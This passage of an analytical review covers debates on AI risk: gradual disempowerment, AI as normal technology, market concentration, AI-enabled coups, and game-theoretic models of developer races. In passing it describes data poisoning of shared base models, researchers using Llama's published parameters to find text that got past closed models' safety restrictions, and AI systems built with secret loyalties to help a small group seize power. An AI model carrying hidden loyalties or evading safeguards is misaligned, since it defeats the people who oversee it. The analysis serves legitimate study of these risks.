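In August 2026, Jedlička criticised these scenarios for treating society as a passive observer. He traces this to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. He cites the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects similar resistance to AI, possibly a long conflict between people who depend on it for their living and people who have lost out to it. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

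Resistance might even come before the technology does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause by expecting transformative AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, governments might be forced to stop the work that would lead to a takeover if enough people believe one is close. Repair in the calculation above would then rise suddenly rather than gradually.

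He goes too far when he writes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and mentions a point beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes, boycotts and protest, and explain why they think each would lose force. A fairer criticism is that neither paper works out how strong such resistance would be or when it would come.

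*Gradual Disempowerment*, published more than a year before Jedlička's critique, already contained the main reply to it, which is that resisting puts people at a disadvantage against competitors who don't resist. Suppose half of an industry keeps people in charge of its decisions and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other half hands them to AI and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the firms that kept people in charge have 21 per cent of the market, even though none of them has switched to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same among states, where a country that keeps people in its defence ministry may fall behind one that does not.

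This reply overlooks that laws can bind all competitors at once, as Britain's factory acts did when they limited working hours in every textile mill in the country. A parliament can resist competitive pressure much more easily than a lone objector can. The reply is stronger for competition between countries, because no parliament governs them all. But Jedlička points out that the European Union, China and the United States are already taking different paths, so any loss of human influence would probably not be uniform. The two sides disagree about whether the more cautious of them can stay cautious under competitive pressure.

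The timing of society's response may matter more than its strength. Hollywood writers were able to win limits on studios' use of AI by striking in 2023 because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers have the most power while AI is still poor at their jobs, when few of them feel threatened, and the least once the threat is plain. In the row of the table where repair stays at 5, if society instead notices the problem after year 12 and then raises repair by 2 points every year, twice as fast as damage grows, the stock eventually recovers. But it first falls to 36, and for 14 years in a row it is too low to survive the shock.

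Jedlička concedes much of this. He accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that crushing a revolt may strengthen a government, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. One of his own mechanisms also weakens his argument. Countries find it hard to abandon a technical standard once they have built on it. His example is the width of railway tracks, which Parliament settled for Great Britain in 1846. Offices that have reorganized around AI may find it just as hard to go back.

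### A long way from capability to impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think the danger lies in deployment, but they find this reassuring. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many steps separate a more capable model from any effect on society. Since benefits and harms appear only when somebody puts a system to use, people can step in at many points. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be as profound and as slow.

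Narayanan divides the path into four stages in a presentation entitled *AI as Normal Technology*, and each has its own speed limit.

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. They tend to crowd into the same few ideas.
2. Companies turn it into a product. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet a lawyer, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, and a product has to be reliable as well as clever.
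3. People learn to use it, at the pace at which people learn.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged them around it.

Narayanan expects all this to take decades, so even fast progress at the first stage is weak evidence about the speed of the last.

Slow adoption offers less protection than this suggests if institutions are also slow to repair harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems this causes. An institution like that will be slow to adopt AI, but also slow to respond when AI causes trouble elsewhere. Chatbots, meanwhile, reached the public without any organisation having to restructure first. Internal deployment also weakens the argument, because if agents cause harm on their developer's own network,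 outsiders will have had hardly any of the chances to intervene that the argument relies on.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know which harms will come. They point out that the 2021 forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, were remarkably accurate about the technology but largely wrong about its social effects, as he has accepted. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, including a free press and fair labour markets, rather than try to foresee and prevent every harm. They also oppose attempts to keep AI in a few hands. Narayanan argues that such attempts concentrate corporate and government power and make shocks more sudden when they come.

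Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate what advanced systems could do. He argues that human abilities did not evolve for tasks like forecasting elections, so there is no reason to suppose that people are anywhere near the best possible at them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biology does not limit what people can do. People forecast better than their ancestors because they have polls, statistics and computers, and better AI will be one more tool. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting or persuasion, and experiments can test this.

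Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is about power rather than skill. However often an AI system redesigns itself, it still has to wait for data from the real world, for permission and for other people to act. This argument works better for hospitals and banks than for people who spread a virus or break into a computer, since they don't ask for permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be)" outside the system. This implies that some limits exist only as long as people keep them in place, and Kulveit and colleagues' central argument is that competition will lead people to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this when they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

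Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would count against their view. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient. If agents cross one in law or accounting, a profession that still takes twenty years to change would support their claim that a long causal chain separates capability from impact, while one that changes in two would show that they were wrong about the barriers. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

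## How control by a few firms could be dangerous

In *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes between the development, supply and control of AI, where control means deciding what the systems do. He thinks development is clearly concentrating and supply is probably consolidating, but control is still widely spread because huge numbers of users choose their own tasks for AI.

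Barnett considers control the most important of these for the danger of an AI takeover. He argues that a takeover by one unified AI agent is much less plausible if many people direct AI systems towards different ends, even if only a few companies trained the models. But copies of the same model all have whatever aims their training gave them, even when their users give them different orders. If those aims were bad, the variety of orders would be a poor defence. The developer also decides what its model refuses to do, and can quickly change that for every user. Users and developers therefore share control, and it is hard to tell who has more until they want different things.

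### Why so few companies build the best models

Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question with it costs very little. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that this pushes the market for the best models towards monopoly. If a company spends $1 billion to train a model that will be out of date in a year, and then $60 a year to serve each customer, its average cost per customer falls as it gains customers.

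| Customers | Training cost per customer | Running cost per customer | Lowest price that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $60 | $1,060 |
| 10 million | $100 | $60 | $160 |
| 100 million | $10 | $60 | $70 |

If the price is $100, a company with 100 million customers makes a profit of $3 billion a year. A rival with 10 million customers and an equally good model loses $600 million. Its investors may cover the loss if they expect it to grow, so the larger company does not necessarily win.

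Rising training costs make it harder for developers to keep up. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. If customers together pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, the market can support at most 30 developers that spend $1 billion each on training, but only three that spend $10 billion each. Revenue is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether revenue or training costs will grow faster.

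A newcomer with money still cannot buy everything it needs. Most AI chips come from one designer, Nvidia. Good training text is scarce, and many news sites block the programs developers use to collect it, while Google and Meta can train on what people post on their platforms. Researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

A company that already has a good model can also enter new markets cheaply, because the same model can plan a holiday and check computer code. Economists call this an economy of scope. Google designs its own chips, trains models on them and builds the models into Gmail. Combining several stages of production in one company is called vertical integration. It can lower prices, because fewer companies each add a profit margin, but a rival may have to enter several markets at once to compete.

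Vipra and Korinek's forecast did not hold up well at first. In 2023 they described a market that OpenAI led by a wide margin. By November 2024 they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had reached the top three in a popular ranking within 17 months. They called the competition fierce but warned that the market could still tip towards a few winners, as online platform markets did after years of losses. The comparison is imperfect because people join a social network to reach its other members, while a chatbot is hardly more useful to one person because others use it.

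Korinek and Vipra also describe a cause of concentration that social networks never had. A developer whose unreleased model is best at programming can use it to build the next model sooner than its rivals can. This is Good's feedback loop inside a single company, and if the loop is strong enough, the leader's advantage keeps growing. Concentration would then result from rising capability, so the two views of where the danger lies would describe the same process.

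### Customers who cannot leave

A company can sell below cost until its rivals give up, wait for customers to build their businesses around its model, and then raise the price. The plan fails if customers can easily switch to another supplier, or if new rivals appear once the price is high. Switching between language models is still fairly easy.

Max von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, accepts this and agrees that the market for personal agents is still competitive. But he expects agents to be much harder to leave than chatbots. An agent that books trips, answers email and pays bills gradually learns its user's habits and gains access to their bank, calendar and social-media accounts. If a user would need two days to set up a rival agent and values that time at $300, the current supplier can charge up to $300 more than the rival before switching is worthwhile.

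Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, adds that large companies can attract users through their existing products. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, and Meta bundles its own with WhatsApp and Instagram. The owner of a dominant agent could charge sellers high commissions and steer users towards whatever pays it most. Users would find this hard to detect because they would see only the options the agent showed them.

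His argument depends on users being unable to take their history and permissions with them, which laws could change. Many countries made telephone companies let customers keep their numbers when they moved to a competitor, and von Thun wants similar rules to make agents work with rival services. But a list of preferences would be easier to transfer than everything an agent has learned from years of use.

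Dependence on a dominant AI supplier is more dangerous than the high prices it might charge. A supplier that starts to compete with its customers has a reason to cut them off, and businesses built on its model might not survive losing access. If a tax office or a police force depends on the same supplier, its government will be reluctant to punish that supplier for anything. High prices are far from catastrophic, and Vipra and Korinek point out that a monopolist usually sells less than competing firms would, which is an advantage if the product harms people who did not buy it.

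### One flaw in many places

A hospital, a bank and a shop may all use adaptations of the same model, even if each thinks it has its own AI system. Vipra and Korinek warn that errors in the original can carry over into the adapted versions, and that nobody may notice until the systems are in use. An attacker could exploit this by tampering with the original model's training data, a method called data poisoning.

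Staff are supposed to catch such mistakes, but their employers may give them reasons not to. Vipra and Korinek describe American hospitals where nurses can override an algorithm's assessment with a doctor's approval, but face a penalty if the algorithm turns out to be right. A nurse may therefore follow advice she believes is wrong. If many hospitals have such rules, the staff's formal power to override the algorithm does little to stop a shared error.

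Adding a second supplier can do more to prevent every hospital from losing service at once than switching to a more reliable single supplier. Suppose one model serves every hospital and fails on one day in 1,000. Every hospital then loses service at once about every 2.7 years. Suppose instead that half the hospitals use one model and half use another, and that each model fails ten times as often, on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both models fail on the same day only about once in 27 years.

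This calculation assumes that the models fail independently, but they may make similar mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text and use similar methods. If one model had a 50 per cent chance of failing whenever the other did, both would fail on one day in 200, and the hospitals would be worse off than with the single better model. Breaking up a monopoly would therefore do little good if the new companies all sold near-copies of the same product.

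It is also unclear how often a shared failure would do lasting damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most organisations recovered within days, and some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand. The fault had nothing to do with AI, but it illustrates that avoiding a collapse depends on having someone who can repair the system and people who remember how to work without it in the meantime.

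### Companies that shape their own rules

Concentration makes lobbying easier to organise. Suppose a weaker safety law would save the industry $300 million and a campaign for it would cost $20 million. If there are three equal companies, each saves $100 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If there are a hundred, each saves only $3 million and would rather let others pay. Such lobbying can lead to what economists call regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain.

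Vipra and Korinek found that the largest companies lobbied both to avoid regulation and to increase it. Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to place duties on businesses that use general-purpose models rather than on the developers. The heads of Google and OpenAI also asked for more regulation of AI. More regulation could also protect them from smaller competitors, because a rule that costs every developer $50 million a year adds 50 cents per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $50 for one with a million.

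If asking for rules and opposing them both count as signs of regulatory capture, no company can be cleared of it. A better test would be whether the final law takes away something the biggest developers fought to keep.

The argument also depends on the companies wanting the same thing. But a developer that sells access to its model and one that gives its model away will want different laws, and each has an interest in exposing the other's failures. Industries with thousands of small members can also have influence; farm subsidies, for example, are hard to cut. Capture matters for the larger dispute because every remedy for high prices, dependence or shared failures needs an authority willing to use it, and capture can make authorities less willing.

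### Seizing power

Nearly everyone who has seized a country has needed help from many others, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They describe three ways a small group might gain the advantage. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, insiders could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could have sole access to abilities that make a coup possible.

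*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their models internally, describes a scenario in which only a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model, before anyone outside knows what it can do. Without proper oversight, they begin to use it for their own ends. A company could also gain power without anyone plotting to seize it, if a government came to depend on the company's AI for its most important strategic operations.

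In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs count a concentration of power as extreme only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that became enormously rich but left elections and courts alone would not qualify, nor would a coup that failed after a month.

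The last condition is the hardest to meet, since even dictators have had to keep generals and intelligence chiefs on their side. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could replace these allies. Many regimes have also ended when their ruler died, but values built into AI systems might outlast the person who chose them. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough surveillance could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government.

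A lead might also grow by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument about whole economies that Ord makes about developers. A country one year ahead of a rival has an economy twice as large if output doubles every year, and 16 times as large if it doubles every three months. The leader could use that year to buy up rare minerals or the best sites for power stations before others understood their value.

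This danger arises only when AI has passed a capability threshold and a few firms control it. Below that threshold, an AI system needs people to guard its data centres, repair power lines and carry weapons, and those people can refuse to help. The threshold is probably lower in a state that has already automated its police and army, because a plotter could take over the existing machines.

The weakest premise seems to be that a private company could hide its lead and its intentions for long enough. The state can arrest an executive and cut off a data centre's electricity. A head of state who wanted to stay in office would have fewer such problems, and could order several competing developers to cooperate. Competition between companies is therefore a better defence against an ambitious executive than against an ambitious head of state. Stead and Hobbs list control seized through policy, force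 or coercion among their routes, and call the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot.

### The case for fewer developers

Many people who worry about dangerous capabilities would still prefer a small number of developers. Inspectors can monitor three companies more easily than three hundred, and three can more easily agree to delay a model that looks unsafe. Wide access would give anyone who wanted to make a virus, for example, the ability to do so.

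When one developer publishes its model's parameters, it can also weaken the safeguards on other developers' models. Vipra and Korinek describe how, in 2023, researchers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama model to find text that got past the safety restrictions of leading closed models. Keeping parameters secret therefore protected the closed models' developers less than they might have expected.

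Fewer companies would not necessarily race less. Competition can tempt developers to spend less time on safety research, but two rivals can race as hard as ten, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Vipra and Korinek note that a monopolist has larger profits to spend on more powerful models, and more bargaining power over its chip suppliers and workers. Concentration might therefore speed up dangerous work.

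Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that competition authorities should keep the market contestable, which means that a new company could enter it if the leaders served customers badly. The authorities could block harmful mergers and exclusive deals for computing power, and break companies up as a last resort. Vipra and Korinek also wanted regulators to treat the most advanced developers rather like electricity companies, with standards for safety, quality and fair access. These aims can conflict, because strict standards cost money to meet and burden new companies most. Competition law can also hinder safety, because developers who agree to hold back a dangerous model are restricting supply, as a cartel does. Vipra and Korinek therefore want the authorities to say in advance which safety agreements they will allow.

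A year later, Korinek and Vipra saw a sharper conflict between competition and safety. They suggest requiring developers to share research results and quickly give outsiders access to their most capable tools, so that a leading developer can't use its AI to widen its lead. But if those tools can help someone build a weapon, sharing them gives more people that help. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may have to take priority over competition once AI poses serious safety risks. This amounts to a capability threshold for competition policy, though they do not say how high it should be or who should decide that a model has crossed it.

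Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping AI in a few hands. They would rather protect the targets of attacks, for instance with better email filters against fraud, than rely on keeping capable models away from attackers. This approach is reasonable for software, which defenders can repair quickly, but much riskier for a new biological virus. Their disagreement with people who want fewer developers therefore depends largely on which attacks AI makes easier, and how soon.

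Barnett's distinctions suggest a compromise. A government could allow only a few closely inspected developers, require them to license their models to many suppliers, and let users decide what the systems do within the law. That would preserve some competition without requiring hundreds of companies to train dangerous models. But each supplier that runs its own copy would give thieves another place to steal the parameters, and the government would have to guard every one of these sites.

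## Economic models of racing between developers

Having fewer developers would make AI safer only if they also hurried less, and that depends on why they hurry. Economists study this with game-theoretic models, in which each firm does whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals do. Most of the problem appears even with only two firms.

### Two firms and one disaster

Each firm can race or pause. If both pause, each earns 45, say in billions of dollars. If both race, better products would earn them 50 each, but there is a chance p of a disaster that ends all profit, so each can expect 50(1 − p). If only one races, it takes most of the customers and would earn 80, while its rival would earn 20. The chance of disaster is halved because only one firm is doing dangerous work, so the racer can expect 80(1 − p/2) and its rival 20(1 − p/2).

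When p is 0.5, a firm's expected profits are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | 45 | 15 |
| Firm races | 60 | 25 |

Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect 25 each, although they could have had 45 each by both pausing. The same is true at every p below 0.75, where racing against a rival that races yields 50(1 − p), more than the 20(1 − p/2) from pausing. Against a rival that pauses, racing is better until p reaches 0.875. Yet once p exceeds 0.1, 50(1 − p) is less than 45, so both firms would do better by pausing together. Between 0.1 and 0.75, two sensible firms therefore race and take a risk that neither wants.

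These calculations leave out harm to anyone other than the firms, so a disaster costs each firm only its own profits, whether it kills nobody or a hundred million people. Even if the firms could make a binding agreement, they would want one only if p were above 0.1, while the public might want one at p = 0.001.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which any number of teams decide how much safety to give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins the race. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with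 nothing. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The result depends on what the teams know. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where the maximum skill is 2 and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

| Whose skill each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
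|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk here because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to fear from its own recklessness. Information about the teams' relative strength also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, because a team would rather lose to a rival it can tolerate than face a disaster.

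Adding teams increases the risk when winning depends mainly on cutting corners, but can reduce it when winning depends mainly on skill. If the maximum skill is 10, cutting corners gains a team little. When each team knows only its own skill, the risk is then 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The teams in this model choose once and never see what the others do. Real developers can watch each other, slow down and speed up again, so later models let firms respond.

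### Who stops first?

The two-firm example assumed that two racing firms are twice as dangerous as one. But if the danger comes from the most advanced system anywhere, a lone racer is as dangerous as a pair. The lone racer can expect 80(1 − p) and its rival 20(1 − p). Once p is above about 0.44, a firm does best to pause if its rival pauses. If its rival races, it does better to race too, because 50(1 − p) is more than 20(1 − p) for any p below 1. Above the 0.44 threshold, neither firm would break a pause if it were sure the other was keeping it, so the difficulty is for each firm to be sure that the other has paused.

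Company heads have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would make coordination possible.

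In the model, two firms improve their technology at a steady rate until they stop for good. The danger depends only on the leader's level and ends when both have stopped. A firm gains by continuing as long as the next step adds proportionally more to its future profits than it adds to the chance of losing them. For example, a firm continues if another month would raise profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent chance of disaster, but wants to stop if those figures are reversed.

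If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop at or before a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm can safely stop first because its rival will notice and find it unprofitable to continue alone. Competition still takes them further than a monopolist would go. With the figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a monopolist stops at level 1.9, while two competing firms may go as far as 3.5, where the danger is nearly twice as high.

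If one firm stops racing and its rival is slow to detect this, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. When detection is slower than a certain threshold, both firms racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

The outcome also depends on trust, which Fudenberg and Koh define as a firm's belief that its rival is rational and would stop if stopping were in its interest, rather than a kind that never stops. They consider a case where the danger is already high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. With little trust, they find, the firms always race until disaster. With a moderate amount, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

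Better monitoring can at first make firms less likely to stop. In an example with invented numbers, two firms both plan to stop today, but each sees a 20 per cent chance that the other never will. A firm that stops when its rival never does loses 10, so waiting for proof that the rival has stopped saves it 2 on average. But waiting also prolongs the danger, which brings a 1 per cent chance each month of losing 45. If proof takes a year to arrive, the expected loss from waiting is about 5, and the firm does better to stop today. If proof takes only a month, the expected loss is less than 0.5, so both firms wait and neither stops. Monitoring that was faster still would help, because a firm that stopped first would lose almost nothing before a rational rival followed.

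In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their progress and outsiders to be able to verify it, much as nuclear arms control did. This is right if verification is quick, but where firms only partly trust each other, a moderate improvement in monitoring could leave them worse off.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. He points out that if a catastrophe does the same harm to both sides whoever causes it, its size drops out of the decision to deploy, just as (1 − p) appears on both sides of the comparison with a racing rival above. A bigger catastrophe therefore doesn't deter firms, and only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off. Tan also doubts that smaller disasters would serve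 as warnings, because they leave the prize for winning unchanged.

This contradicts *Racing to Ruin*, in which greater danger makes firms stop earlier. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will continue whatever happens, so waiting does not reduce the danger. Greater danger makes a firm hold back only if holding back can change what its rival does. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race begins, find that cooperation is stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

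Tan proposes either making the firm that deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage or sharing the winnings so that coming second is bearable. Liability would have to be twice the loss each side suffers, because there are two sides. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Tan replies that liability could still deter a firm from deploying an untested system, because the firm can't know beforehand whether a failure would be small enough for a court to punish or so large that no courts would survive.

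### Keeping pace with safety research

Developers talk more often about slowing down until safety work catches up than about stopping permanently. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. In the model, safety research and institutions can handle systems up to a capability threshold, which rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the most advanced system is at or below the threshold. Once a system is above it, the danger remains, even during a pause, until safety catches up.

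The firms' choice depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from speed. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster.

- If systems above the threshold carry less than a 5 per cent yearly chance of disaster, racing pays even for the two firms together, and they will not hold back permanently.
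- Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Firms that expect restraint keep to the threshold, and firms that expect a race join it.
- Above 10 per cent, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

If safety advanced at 90 per cent of full speed, the limits would fall to 1 and 2 per cent, because the firms would give up less by waiting for it. Spending on safety research could therefore make restraint easier and each system safer.

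The results show that firms' self-interest offers little protection. With the original figures, a 4 per cent annual risk of disaster would not slow the firms down, although it amounts to about a one-in-three chance over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh measure the harm from a disaster only by the firms' lost profits, and note that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about losses to society.

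They also examine what happens if a firm's newest systems stay hidden until it deploys them. With a one-year delay, a firm that secretly races can gain the equivalent of half a year's full-speed work before anyone notices. When the danger is between 5 and 10 per cent, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. If firms discount future profits by 20 per cent a year and the danger is a constant 6 per cent, the longest delay that sustains restraint is about 17 months. If the danger is 5.5 per cent, it is about eight months.

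Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A shorter delay would make restraint possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because a race remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the delay is.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the forces behind a race. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable during a takeoff period, which begins when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries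 a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time, where one point is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. If a developer counted the whole industry's losses from a catastrophe, arriving a month earlier would be worth as much to it as avoiding 2.75 points of danger. Of this, 0.25 points come from earlier profits and 2.5 from a better chance of winning the main commercial prize. But a developer counts only its own losses, a third of the industry's, so it will accept a month's delay only if that removes at least three times as much danger, or about 8.3 points. Developers under a common rule would accept the same delay for 0.25 points, because they would count all the losses and one of them would win the prize whatever their speed.

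| What makes developers hurry, besides wanting profits sooner | Danger that a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and ignoring rivals' losses | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| The prize only | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| Ignoring rivals' losses only | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

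The common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. Two forces account for the gap between a 75 per cent risk and a 6 per cent risk, and the share due to the prize depends on which force is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap, while removing it second closes 39 per cent, an average of 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

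Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers in the model would spend half their computing power on capability, as the scenario assumes. The figures therefore show how much the prize must matter if developers spend that much, not that it drives real companies this hard. The common rule also amounts to a near-standstill lasting almost six years, which no government is likely to impose. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by only a year, it could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent at best.

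In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of developers, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Developers race faster because each extra rival is one more firm to take the prize from, and because each developer bears a smaller share of the losses it risks. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of firms. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, each may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

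One careful company acting alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as the common rule would if it bound all three companies. If that company cuts its capability research to the level the rule sets, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. If the audits led every developer to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent. Without such a rule, developers would use part of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of computing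 power. The model shows that the audits would leave each company's reward for speed in place, but it cannot predict how well they would work.

More surprisingly, developers in Gan's model would slow to the pace set by a common rule if they all published every finding immediately. None could get ahead, and each one's work would bring the danger closer for everyone, itself included. But the catastrophe in the model is a developer losing control of its own system. The model leaves out people who would use published findings to make a weapon and foreign rivals who would read them. Real releases are also late and incomplete, so the publisher keeps some of its lead.

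The main results hold only under certain conditions. If takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, or carries less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, it is never best for developers to spend half their computing power on capability, however strong the competition. Most importantly, the benefit of delay depends entirely on what safety researchers learn during it. If they learned nothing, going slower would only lengthen the time spent exposed to a dangerous system, and in Gan's calculation even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

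### Where competition makes products safer

Competition does not always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) studies a market in which one supplier sells access to a language model and several firms build competing products on it. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The paper covers only everyday failures like this, not catastrophes.

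Each agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, through fines or a damaged reputation. Extra safety training therefore lowers its costs and lets it win customers from the other agencies. But a customer who switches agencies adds nothing to the agencies' combined profit, so competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize that profit.

The supplier may spend too little on safety because it has to bargain for a share of what that work is worth to others. If better training would save five agencies $6 million each, it is worth $30 million. A supplier that can recover only a third of this through higher fees gets $10 million, so it won't do the training if it costs $15 million. Making the supplier liable for accidents leads to similar results, according to Tsoy. A legal minimum raises safety at both levels, but a very strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption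 or drive the supplier out of the market.

Firms compete for business in both Gan's model and Tsoy's. Faster firms win it in Gan's model, and everyone shares the danger. Tsoy's model favors safer firms because a firm with an unsafe product pays for the accidents. Competition is therefore more likely to help with failures that customers notice and can trace to a seller than with a shared hazard.

Vipra and Korinek make a related argument for concentration, which is that a producer with little competition may take fuller account of the risks it creates because it has no rivals whose losses it can ignore. But a monopolist still counts only its own losses, and Tsoy's model suggests that it would also lose a reason to improve everyday safety.

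### A threshold inside a market

Most of these models of catastrophe attribute the danger to building advanced systems rather than to their widespread use. In *Racing to Ruin*, only development creates risk, so firms that have stopped developing can keep selling their existing systems without risk. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the danger arises when the winner finishes its AI. Gan attributes half the danger to training stronger models and half to having them in use, but it does not rise with the number of customers. In the version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with hidden systems, the danger begins at deployment but depends on the systems' capabilities rather than on how many people rely on them. These models therefore cannot be used to test the claim that harm builds up as institutions come to depend on AI.

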